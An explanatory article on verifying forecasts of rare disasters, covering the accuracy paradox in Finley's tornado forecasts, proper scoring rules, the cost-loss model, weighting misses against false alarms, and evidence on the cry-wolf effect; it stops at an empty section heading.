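# Weighting misses and false alarms when verifying forecasts of rare catastrophes

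## Why does counting correct forecasts fail for rare events?

Forecast verification is the systematic comparison of forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists developed most of its methods, and people who forecast avalanches, earthquakes, solar flares and political events now use them too. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which publishes a guide to the subject under the World Meteorological Organization, gives three reasons to verify forecasts: to monitor how good they are, to find out what forecasters are getting wrong, and to compare forecasting systems.

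Counting right and wrong forecasts works tolerably well for common events such as rain, but it is harder to judge forecasts of rare, destructive events this way. A tornado forecaster may make thousands of predictions in a season, nearly all of them correct predictions of "no tornado". The few dozen interesting cases are the tornadoes the forecaster predicted, the ones the forecaster missed, and the false alarms. How well the forecaster did then depends on how heavily a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Specialists have disagreed about how to score such forecasts since the 1880s.

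### The two-by-two table

The simplest kind of forecast is a yes or a no. Combined with what happens, it has four possible results.

| | Event occurs | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast "yes"** | a: hit | b: false alarm |
| **Forecast "no"** | c: miss | d: correct rejection |

The letters stand for the number of cases in each cell, and n is their total. The Joint Working Group's guide has a made-up year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct rejections. These counts give the following values.

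| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Rain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (s) | (a + c)/n | share of occasions on which the event occurs | 29% |
| Hit rate (H) | a/(a + c) | share of events that the forecaster predicted | 78% |
| False alarm rate (F) | b/(b + d) | share of non-events for which the forecast was "yes" | 15% |
| False alarm ratio | b/(a + b) | share of warnings that no event followed | 32% |

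The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio are easy to confuse. The rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions when no event happened, and the ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. When events are rare, there are so many occasions without one that a forecaster can have a tiny false alarm rate and a very large false alarm ratio.

Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, put the national "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 at 0.76, but that figure is the ratio, and it means that only about one warning in four came true. A rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters issued tornado warnings on three quarters of all the occasions without a tornado. A later correction by the same researchers, *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), also surveyed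 the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It suggested calling the rate the "probability of false detection" and the ratio the "probability of false alarm", though these terms are arguably not much clearer.

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that came true, (a + d)/n. In the rain example it is 83%. Someone who said "no rain" every day of that year would have been right 71% of the time, so accuracy does reflect the forecaster's work in this case.

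### Finley's tornado forecasts

With tornadoes it does not. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experimental forecasting program, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy described in *The Finley Affair* (1996). Twice a day Finley studied the surface weather maps and labelled each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He counted a tornado forecast as correct if one or more funnel clouds passed clearly within the district in that time. He had over 800 reporting stations, and admitted that their coverage was inadequate. His results from March to May were these:

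| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast "tornado"** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Forecast "no tornado"** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%, but his hit rate was 55% and his false alarm ratio was 72%. His false alarm rate was only 2.6%. Accuracy also changed little between his good and bad months. It was 94.3% in March, when 6 of his 43 tornado forecasts came true, and 98.6% for the eight-hour forecasts in May, when 8 of 10 did.

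Critics replied within weeks. A letter to *Science* in August, signed only "G.", pointed out that someone who knew nothing about tornadoes could predict none for a whole season and be right 95% of the time. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert then calculated that, in Finley's own data, a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2% of the time. This problem is now called the accuracy paradox.

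If Finley had changed all 100 of his tornado forecasts to "no tornado", the 72 false alarms would have become correct rejections and the 28 hits would have become misses, for a net gain of 44 correct forecasts. Forecasting an event raises expected accuracy only when the event is more likely than not, and a tornado in a given district over a given eight hours almost never is. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, object to accuracy because it gives forecasters of rare disasters an incentive to predict that nothing will happen, which is usually the more dangerous error.

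Gilbert did not think Finley's work worthless. He called it encouraging, and located the fallacy in treating predictions of rare events like predictions of frequent ones "without any system of weighting", in a passage that Halbert quotes in *Library Series* (2021). His own proposal was to ask how many hits a forecaster would get by luck. If someone scattered the same 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, each would have a 51 in 2,803 chance of meeting a tornado, so the expected number of hits is

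(a + b)(a + c)/n = (100 × 51)/2,803 ≈ 1.8.

Finley had 28 hits, a little over 15 times as many as expected by chance. Gilbert credited the excess of about 26 hits to skill. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado has no hits and would be expected to have none by chance, so the excess is zero. Gilbert's correction therefore ranks Finley well above this forecaster, reversing their ranking by accuracy.

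He also turned the excess into a ratio. He counted the occasions on which a tornado was either predicted or observed, subtracted the lucky hits from that count, and divided the excess by the result. Finley scored 0.216 out of a possible 1. Others proposed rival formulas, including the ones that meteorologists now call the Peirce and Heidke skill scores.

Between 2001 and 2010, forecasters in the Max Millennium program, which coordinates observations of the Sun, issued watches for major solar flares. *Performance of Major Flare Watches from the Max Millennium Program (2001-2010)* (2015) reports that their accuracy was 93.8%, while never issuing a watch would have scored 97.8%. The paper treats the 93.8% as misleading and relies on other measures, which do show skill. Careful work on rare events now tends to do the same. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific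 location* (2026), for example, requires that a score remain informative when the base rate is very low.

### Accuracy, skill and value

Skill, in the vocabulary of the field, means accuracy relative to some reference forecast. The reference may be chance, persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology (the long-term average). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the usual form of a skill score:

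(forecaster's score − reference score)/(perfect score − reference score).

The skill score equals 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the reference, and less than 0 for one who does worse. Measured by accuracy, Finley's skill is 0.36 if the reference is random guessing with his own proportion of tornado forecasts. If the reference is a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, his skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. Correcting for chance therefore gives Finley a positive score only because it compares him with someone who also forecasts 100 tornadoes.

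Skill is still a statement about how forecasts match outcomes. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three senses in which a forecast can be good:

- *Consistency*: it matches what the forecaster actually believes.
- *Quality*: it matches what happens. Accuracy and skill both belong here.
- *Value*: it brings an economic or other benefit to people who use it in making decisions.

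A forecast can have high quality but little value, or the reverse. The Joint Working Group's example of high quality and little value is a prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. In the reverse case, a weather model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong places. Its forecast would score very poorly on most standard measures, but it might be very useful to a forecaster writing the public bulletin.

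The difference between misses and false alarms matters when judging a forecast's value. The Joint Working Group accepts that forecasters may be justified in deliberately overforecasting a rare event, or predicting it more often than it occurs, when a miss is expensive, and gives fog at airports as an example. Murphy observed in 1991, in a passage that Ebert and Milne quote, that forecasts of rare and severe events generally do this because people widely see misses as the more serious error. Finley predicted about twice as many tornadoes as he observed, but the table can't show whether that was a fault in his forecasts or a sensible precaution.

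### Probability forecasts and proper scoring rules

A yes-or-no forecast also hides how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. Finley's "favourable" might have meant a 30% chance of a tornado or a 90% chance. Somebody had to decide how likely a tornado must be to justify a warning, and that choice implies a judgement about whether a miss or a false alarm is worse. A probability forecast gives the chance and leaves the decision to the user.

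Scoring such forecasts takes more care. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of heavy rain and it pours, the forecast was not thereby wrong. As *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on heavy-rain forecasting, points out, one outcome cannot strictly refute any probability other than 0% or 100%, so a fair assessment needs many cases. For each case a *scoring rule* assigns a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the outcome, and the forecaster's record is the average. Let p be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

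- *Brier score*: (p − x)²
- *Logarithmic score*: −ln p if the event occurs, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, though some writers reverse the signs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic score to Good in 1952. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

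Both scoring rules are strictly proper. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability always raises that penalty. An improper rule encourages *hedging*, which means stating a probability other than the one you believe to improve your expected score.

For example, a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a flood tomorrow. If the forecaster honestly announces 10%, there is a 10% chance of a Brier penalty of 0.9² = 0.81 and a 90% chance of a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, so the average penalty is 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.090. The table gives the same calculation for other announcements, and for a third rule whose penalty is the distance between p and x.

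| Announced probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.108 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.090 | 0.33 | 0.180 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.44 | 0.340 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on the same result.

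The distance rule is improper, though it looks just as reasonable. When a forecaster believes an event has less than a 50% chance of happening, announcing 0% gives the lowest expected penalty. A flood or tornado forecaster who wanted a good score would therefore announce 0% in every such case, which is the accuracy paradox again, with probabilities instead of yes-or-no forecasts.

In practice, a proper score can stop rewarding forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery warn that turning a proper score into a skill score generally makes it improper, although Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. Prizes can also encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that in a winner-takes-all tournament, people in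 second or third place do better to make bolder forecasts than they believe. MacKay admits to switching to more cautious probabilities for the last few games of a football-prediction contest to protect a lead.

A proper score doesn't have to give misses any special weight. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric between an event happening and not happening. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an earthquake that strikes gets a Brier penalty of 0.81, the same as someone who gives a 90% chance to an earthquake that doesn't. MacKay thinks this symmetry is unsuitable for earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, and notes that asymmetric scores can be proper too. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that the choice between proper scores matters because different ones can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

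Plain accuracy has the same symmetry in a cruder form, since it counts a tornado that hits an unwarned town the same as a warning that no tornado follows. Finley made 95 errors, of which 72 were false alarms and 23 were misses. A forecaster who missed all 51 tornadoes and raised 44 false alarms would also have made 95 errors, and would have had the same accuracy of 96.6%.

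## How many false alarms is one miss worth?

Meteorologists who weight misses and false alarms differently usually base the weights on what each one costs a person who acts on the forecast, so the weights depend on the person. For the commercial users in a few published studies, one miss is worth between 7 and 99 false alarms.

### The cost-loss model

Suppose that a fruit grower can protect a crop against frost at a cost C, and will lose L if frost strikes while the crop is unprotected. Protection works completely, costs the same whether or not the frost comes, and is cheaper than the loss. This is the *cost-loss model*, which goes back to work by Anders Ångström in 1922. The grower's expenses are:

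| | Event occurs | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect** | C | C |
| **Do nothing** | L | 0 |

If the probability of frost is q, protecting costs C for certain and doing nothing costs qL on average. The grower should protect when qL is greater than C, which means q is greater than the *cost-loss ratio*, r = C/L. As Richardson points out in *Predictability and economic value*, this rule assumes that the probabilities are reliable, meaning that frost follows about 10% of the forecasts that give it a 10% chance. Forecasters can often correct unreliable probabilities by relabelling them.

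The same table shows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A false alarm costs C when a correct rejection would have cost nothing. A miss costs L when a hit would have cost C, so the extra expense is L − C. One miss is therefore worth

(L − C)/C = (1 − r)/r false alarms.

With r = 0.1, one miss is worth nine false alarms. A grower who protects whenever the chance of frost is 10% will have nine false alarms for every hit and will just break even. At that weight, Finley's errors add up to 72 + 9 × 23 = 279, and those of the imaginary forecaster who had the same accuracy but missed every tornado add up to 44 + 9 × 51 = 503.

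A user with a low ratio should therefore accept warnings that are usually wrong. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, suggest that Aesop's villagers might have done well to tolerate false alarms in as many as 90% of cases, though this works only if people keep responding to the warnings.

Richardson collects estimates of r from earlier studies. The last column converts them into false alarms.

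| Decision | Cost-loss ratio | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drying raisins | 0.03 | 32 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 | 19–49 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 | 7–99 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 7 |

There are few such studies, and none of the decisions they examine involves a catastrophe. But their results agree with a general economic argument, which Richardson also cites, that low ratios are more common than high ones.

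Richardson also shows that the model still works if protection is only partly effective. In that case r is the cost of protection divided by the part of the loss that protection can prevent. If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, r is 0.1. If it prevents only half of that loss, r rises to 0.2, and a miss is worth four false alarms instead of nine. So even a terrible event may not justify many false alarms if people can do little about it once warned.

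### What a forecast is worth to different users

The cost-loss model also measures how much a set of forecasts is worth to a given user. Someone without forecasts can protect every time, at an average expense of C, or never, at an average expense of sL, where s is the base rate. The sensible choice is whichever is cheaper. With perfect forecasts the user would protect only before events, at an average expense of sC. *Relative economic value* is

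V = (expense without forecasts − expense with forecasts)/(expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts).

This is a skill score in which the measure is money, so it is negative if the user would do better to ignore the forecasts. Finley's tornado forecasts would have had the following values for users who protected whenever he forecast a tornado:

| Cost-loss ratio | False alarms per miss | Best policy without forecasts | Value of Finley's forecasts |
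|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 199 | always protect | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | 99 | always protect | 0.15 |
| 0.018 | 54 | either | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 9 | never protect | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | never protect | −0.06 |

Finley's forecasts help anyone whose ratio r lies between 0.0085 and 0.28. A user with r = 0.005 should protect all the time, because Finley's 23 misses would cost more than constant protection. A user with r = 0.3 should ignore the forecasts, because only 28% of his tornado forecasts came true.

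A forecast's value, V, is greatest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. For them, always protecting and never protecting have the same expected cost, so they gain most from knowing when to protect. Their V equals H − F, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is also the Peirce skill score. When events are rare, the users who benefit most are therefore those for whom a miss is worth dozens of false alarms. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of when electricity companies should send out repair crews before storms, found that value peaked at a ratio of 0.022, where one miss is worth 44 false alarms. The peak value was 0.377 for forecasts made one day ahead and 0.302 for those made five days ahead.

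A yes-or-no forecast helps a fairly narrow range of users because the forecaster has already chosen the threshold for them. Richardson examined a single-run forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall. Users with ratios around 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. An ensemble helps more people because it gives a probability, to which each user can apply their own threshold. It consists of many forecasts made with slight variations, and the probability is the share of them that contain the event. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the single forecast had value one day ahead only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. The users the ensemble adds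 at the low end have the most to lose from a miss.

Which of two forecasting systems is more useful can also depend on who is using them. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared the European Centre's physics-based model with its AI model. In some cities in Southern Europe, the physics-based model was better at catching events, so it suited users with low protection costs. The AI model was better at avoiding false alarms and suited users with higher protection costs.

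Published values can be optimistic. *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a reference page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, notes that the usual curves show potential value, which is the value to users who apply the best threshold for their cost/loss ratio. Real users have to choose a threshold from past performance, and may choose badly if the sample is small, as it nearly always is for rare events.

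### Why someone who fears ruin should accept more false alarms

Relative economic value assumes that users care only about their average expense. *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023) lists this assumption among the metric's critical limitations. A farm can go bankrupt after three bad losses in a season even if its long-run average expense would have been low.

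Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, studied the whole distribution of losses. Let S be the total loss over n occasions. Its expected value is

E(S) = nsL − ns(L − C)H + n(1 − s)CF.

Someone who never protects expects to lose nsL. Each hit saves L − C, and each false alarm adds C. The forecasts therefore beat never protecting only if the savings from hits exceed the cost of false alarms, which gives the condition

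H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s].

A warning must be sufficiently more likely before an event than before a non-event. How much more likely depends on how many false alarms the user thinks one miss is worth and on how rare the event is.

Stephenson's example is a month of 30 daily forecasts of a hazard with a base rate of 1/30, such as a freezing day. The loss is L = 1 and protection costs C = 0.1, so r = 0.1 and H must be more than about 3.2 times F. The odds of a warning are ten times as high before an event as before a non-event (an odds ratio of 10). This ratio stays the same however readily the forecaster warns, so H = 10F/(1 + 9F) and more hits always come with more false alarms.

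Expected loss is lowest at F = 0.08 (0.085 before truncation). Stephenson also calculated the *value-at-risk*, a measure from finance. Here it is the 0.99 quantile of the total loss, or the amount that the loss exceeds in only 1% of months. It is lowest at F = 0.23, with nearly three times as many false alarms. Stephenson's formulas give the following results for a month:

| | Never warn | F = 0.08 | F = 0.23 | Always warn |
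|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Expected false alarms | 0 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 29 |
| Expected misses | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected total loss | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 3.00 |
| Chance of three or more misses | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

False alarms are a small and fairly steady expense, whereas misses are large and irregular. Someone who protects every day pays exactly 3.00 every month. Moving from F = 0.08 to F = 0.23 is a step in this direction, and it works rather like buying insurance. It cuts the risk of ruin from 1.5% to 0.2% for a farmer who can survive two unprotected losses in a month but not three. But it also raises the expected loss from 0.81 to 0.99, which is hardly better than having no forecasts. At F = 0.23, avoiding one more miss means accepting about 27 more false alarms, three times the number that would be worthwhile for a farmer who cared only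 about the average loss.

Economists often describe the same preference with a utility function, which gives large losses more than proportional weight. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, used one to evaluate flood forecasts on the Montmorency River in Quebec. In their function, A measures aversion to risk. If L = 1 and C = 0.1, someone indifferent to risk protects when the probability exceeds 10%. The threshold falls to 6.1% with A = 1 and to 1.8% with A = 3, so at A = 3 one miss is worth 54 false alarms.

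This is a reason to act on lower probabilities, but it does not justify exaggerating them. Matte and colleagues found that a forecast's value to a risk-averse user depended closely on how reliably it predicted the highest river flows. They suggested that correcting a tendency to overforecast could make the forecasts more valuable.

Fear of ruin also matters less to someone who can spread the risk. Stephenson shows that, for rare events, the standard deviation of the total loss, divided by the expected loss, approaches 1/√(ns), where ns is the expected number of events. The standard deviation is as large as the expected loss when one event is expected, and a tenth as large when a hundred are. A national insurer with many independent policies should therefore accept fewer false alarms than a single farmer would.

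### Should forecasters hardly ever warn of very rare events?

Stephenson concludes that forecasters trying to minimize expected loss should hardly ever warn of the rarest disasters, unless r falls as events get rarer. Issuing warnings beats never protecting only if the number of warnings per event is less than H/r. For extreme events, forecasts and outcomes typically become independent as the event gets rarer, so H falls towards zero. If r does not fall too, H/r also goes to zero, and forecasters must issue warnings much less often than events occur.

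Some evidence suggests that forecasts lose value in this way. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), a study of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, raised the threshold for an event from 800 to 1,200 nanotesla. Its basic model then had less value and helped a narrower range of users.

However, the conclusion depends on how the loss changes. Rarer storms and floods are usually bigger, and if L grows while C stays the same, r falls. If the event in Stephenson's example were a hundred times rarer and the odds ratio stayed at 10, it would occur about once in eight years instead of once a month.

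| Base rate | Loss | Cost-loss ratio | H/F must exceed | F with lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.08 |
| 1/3,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 333 | 0 |
| 1/3,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 3.0 | 0.09 |

With an odds ratio of 10, H/F can never exceed 10, so the forecaster should never warn of the rarer event if it does no more damage than the common one. If it does a hundred times more damage, the forecaster should warn on about 9% of days, or about 275 times per event. As a rule of thumb, rarity makes warnings harder to justify only if the base rate falls faster than the cost-loss ratio.

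Stephenson excludes this possibility in the limit by assuming that the loss has a finite upper bound, so that r can't go to zero. That is true for any one user, because nobody can lose more than everything they have. But the bound may lie well beyond the events that people forecast. An eight-year flood could easily do a hundred times as much damage as a monthly one, and where damage has a fat tail, losses may keep growing as events get much rarer. Stephenson also says that L could rise or fall as the threshold rises, because more extreme events do more damage where they strike but usually strike a smaller area. His result is therefore correct given its assumptions, but it is a poor guide to a once-in-a-decade disaster unless one knows how r changes. The example with 275 warnings per event also rests on an optimistic assumption that the forecasts stay equally good as the event gets rarer.

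Value-at-risk does not avoid the problem. Stephenson finds that the gap between the two best false alarm rates widens as the base rate falls, but it can't keep widening indefinitely if the period and quantile are fixed. If an event has a 1 in 30,000 chance of happening each day, it has about a 0.1% chance of happening in a 30-day month. A person who never protects then loses nothing in 99.9% of months, so their 0.99 value-at-risk is zero, however large L is. To guard against ruin from such an event, they would need a longer period, a more extreme quantile, or a measure that accounts for how bad the worst 1% of months are.

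The assumption that events are independent is also doubtful, as Stephenson acknowledges. Extreme heat on one day makes extreme heat on the next more likely. This dependence doesn't change the expected loss for given values of s, H and F, because expected losses add up. But it generally increases the variance, because misses cluster, and this gives people who fear ruin more reason to accept extra false alarms.

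Clustering can also raise the expected loss, if a second miss does more damage because people have not recovered from the first. Olivetti and colleagues add a penalty for such compounding losses to relative economic value, which favors more warnings, and another for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms, which favors fewer. The researchers found that these choices strongly affected the value of forecasts, often by enough to overturn conclusions drawn from meteorological skill alone.

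### Scores as averages over users

Someone who publishes forecasts for the public does not know each user's cost-loss ratio. A proper scoring rule deals with this by averaging over many ratios.

To see how, measure expenses in units of L. For a user with ratio r, a false alarm then costs r and a miss costs 1 − r, compared with having known the outcome. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, treat this pair of penalties as an elementary score from which one can build others. Imagine users with ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1, all acting on a forecast of probability p. If the event occurs, the users with ratios above p have failed to protect, and their total penalty is

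∫ₚ¹ (1 − r) dr = (1 − p)²/2.

If the event does not occur, the users with ratios below p have protected for nothing, and their total penalty is

∫₀ᵖ r dr = p²/2.

Doubling these penalties gives the Brier score. For example, if a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an earthquake that then strikes, the Brier penalty is 0.81, which is twice the total regret of the people with ratios above 0.1, who did not prepare.

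The even spread explains why the Brier score can seem insensitive to the quality of forecasts of rare disasters. Half of its weight goes to users with ratios above 0.5, for whom a false alarm is worse than a miss, although real users seem to have mostly low ratios. In Richardson's example, the forecasts were for more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which had a base rate of 0.02. The users who gained most got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts, but the Brier skill score was only 0.06. Accuracy is cruder still, because it puts all its weight on users with r = 0.5. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them.

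One can change the weights. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a general way of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events and every simple choice between two actions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the modern form of the result, in which any sufficiently regular proper score is a weighted average of cost-loss penalties over thresholds, and any such average with non-negative weights is a proper score. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/[r(1 − r)], which is about 101 at r = 0.01 and 4 at r = 0.5. It therefore emphasizes users with very low cost-loss ratios, but it equally emphasizes users with very high ones.

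The weights give a forecaster no reason to misstate a belief. If the forecaster raises the announced probability from p to slightly above p, only people with ratios close to p change their behaviour, and they now protect. They gain from this if the event's true probability is more than p and lose if it is less. So a forecaster who believes the probability is q does best to announce q, however many people there are at each ratio.

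A verifier who wants to stress misses can put more weight on low ratios. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a family of weights proportional to r^(α−1)(1 − r)^(β−1), in which α = β = 1 gives the Brier score up to scale. With α = 1 and β = 9, the average ratio is 0.1, and the worst miss is penalized nine times as heavily as the worst false alarm. If the worst false alarm gets a penalty of 1, someone who gives a 10% chance to an earthquake that strikes gets 3.1, while someone who gives a 90% chance to an earthquake that does not strike gets 1.0. The Brier score would penalize these two forecasts equally.

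Multiplying the Brier penalty by nine whenever the event occurs would be simpler but would make the score improper. A forecaster who believed that an earthquake had a 10% chance would get the best expected score by announcing 50%.

Medical statisticians have made similar proposals. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) applies uneven weights to models that predict a patient's risk of disease. Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range of ratios, such as 5% to 20%, in reply to critics who objected that the Brier score includes ratios no doctor would consider. With that range, forecasts of 1% and 4% would get the same score, since no user with a ratio in the range would act on either. Verifying forecasts of rare catastrophes would require a range that starts much lower.

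Ehm and colleagues also show how to compare forecasters before choosing weights. Their *Murphy diagram* plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the cost-loss ratio. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well for every user and under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. Finley's curve is below that of someone who never predicts a tornado for ratios up to 0.28, and above it at higher ratios. Critics who said he was worse than this forecaster were right about users for whom a miss is worth less than about 2.6 false alarms.

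### Who should set the ratio?

Choosing a cost-loss ratio means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is, and philosophers have argued about whether that is a scientist's job. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) held that scientists can't avoid it, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

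Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. The cost-loss model supports him. If one person should act when the chance of flooding reaches 2% and another when it reaches 20%, both can use a forecast of 5% to decide for themselves, but a forecaster who announces only "no flood" has made the decision for them.

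Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has still judged that the evidence is good enough. This seems right, but it does not show that the forecaster must also choose the user's threshold. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She relies partly on the form in which advisers must communicate their results and partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

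Jeffrey's division of labour is hard to apply to public warnings, because a town has one siren and somebody must choose a single threshold for everyone who hears it. The forecaster can also publish the probability, but whoever controls the siren still has to weigh some people's losses from a miss against the burden of false alarms on others. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a system for issuing warnings at several levels and a matching method for evaluating them. The weights for misses and false alarms can come from consulting the communities that receive the warnings.

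Verifiers face the same choice as the person at the siren. They can follow Jeffrey and publish a Murphy diagram, leaving readers to look up their own ratios. To rank forecasters with a single number, they have to choose the weights themselves. Using the Brier score means weighting every ratio from 0 to 1 equally.

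## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

In the cost-loss model, every false alarm has the same cost C, however many came before it. Many forecasters believe that false alarms also do harm later, because people learn to ignore warnings. The evidence for this *cry-wolf effect* is mixed. If it is real, a false alarm also adds to the damage from later events, and fewer false alarms are justified to avoid one miss than the model implies.

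### From avoiding the word "tornado" to overforecasting

In 1887 Adolphus Greely, who ran the US government weather service as Chief Signal Officer, argued that tornado predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. For about half a century afterwards, government forecasters avoided the word "tornado" and wrote of "severe local storms" instead. The Weather Bureau dropped its ban on the word in 1938 but discouraged its use until about 1950. Historians usually attribute the policy to fear of panic, which is a different harm from complacency but also makes false alarms worse. If Greely was right about forecasts as good as Finley's, a miss did less than 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, since such forecasts do more harm than good only below that ratio.

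By 1991, when Murphy made the remark about overforecasting that Ebert and Milne quote, forecasters had switched to predicting rare events more often than they occurred. In the United States, for example, forecasters now warn of about seven in ten tornadoes, and about three in four of their tornado warnings are false alarms.

The National Weather Service has partly reversed course since 2012. Its false alarm ratio has fallen, but so have its lead times and the share of tornadoes it warns of. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributes this to a higher threshold for warning, not a change in skill. The Weather Service therefore accepted more misses to get fewer false alarms, which is easier to justify if false alarms lead to deaths.

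### Do more people die where false alarms are common?

The best evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Using a regression on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on the area and period over which they measured it.

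They also found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by doing the reverse. This is striking because a false alarm doesn't directly kill anyone. Without a cry-wolf effect, forecasters who cared only about casualties should warn at the slightest chance of a tornado.

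However, Simmons and Sutter inferred a weaker response from casualties, without observing how people responded to warnings. Regions with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons. The Southeast, for example, has many brief tornadoes, which are hard to forecast, and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. Statistical controls solve this problem only if they account for all the relevant differences.

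### Surveys of people who received warnings

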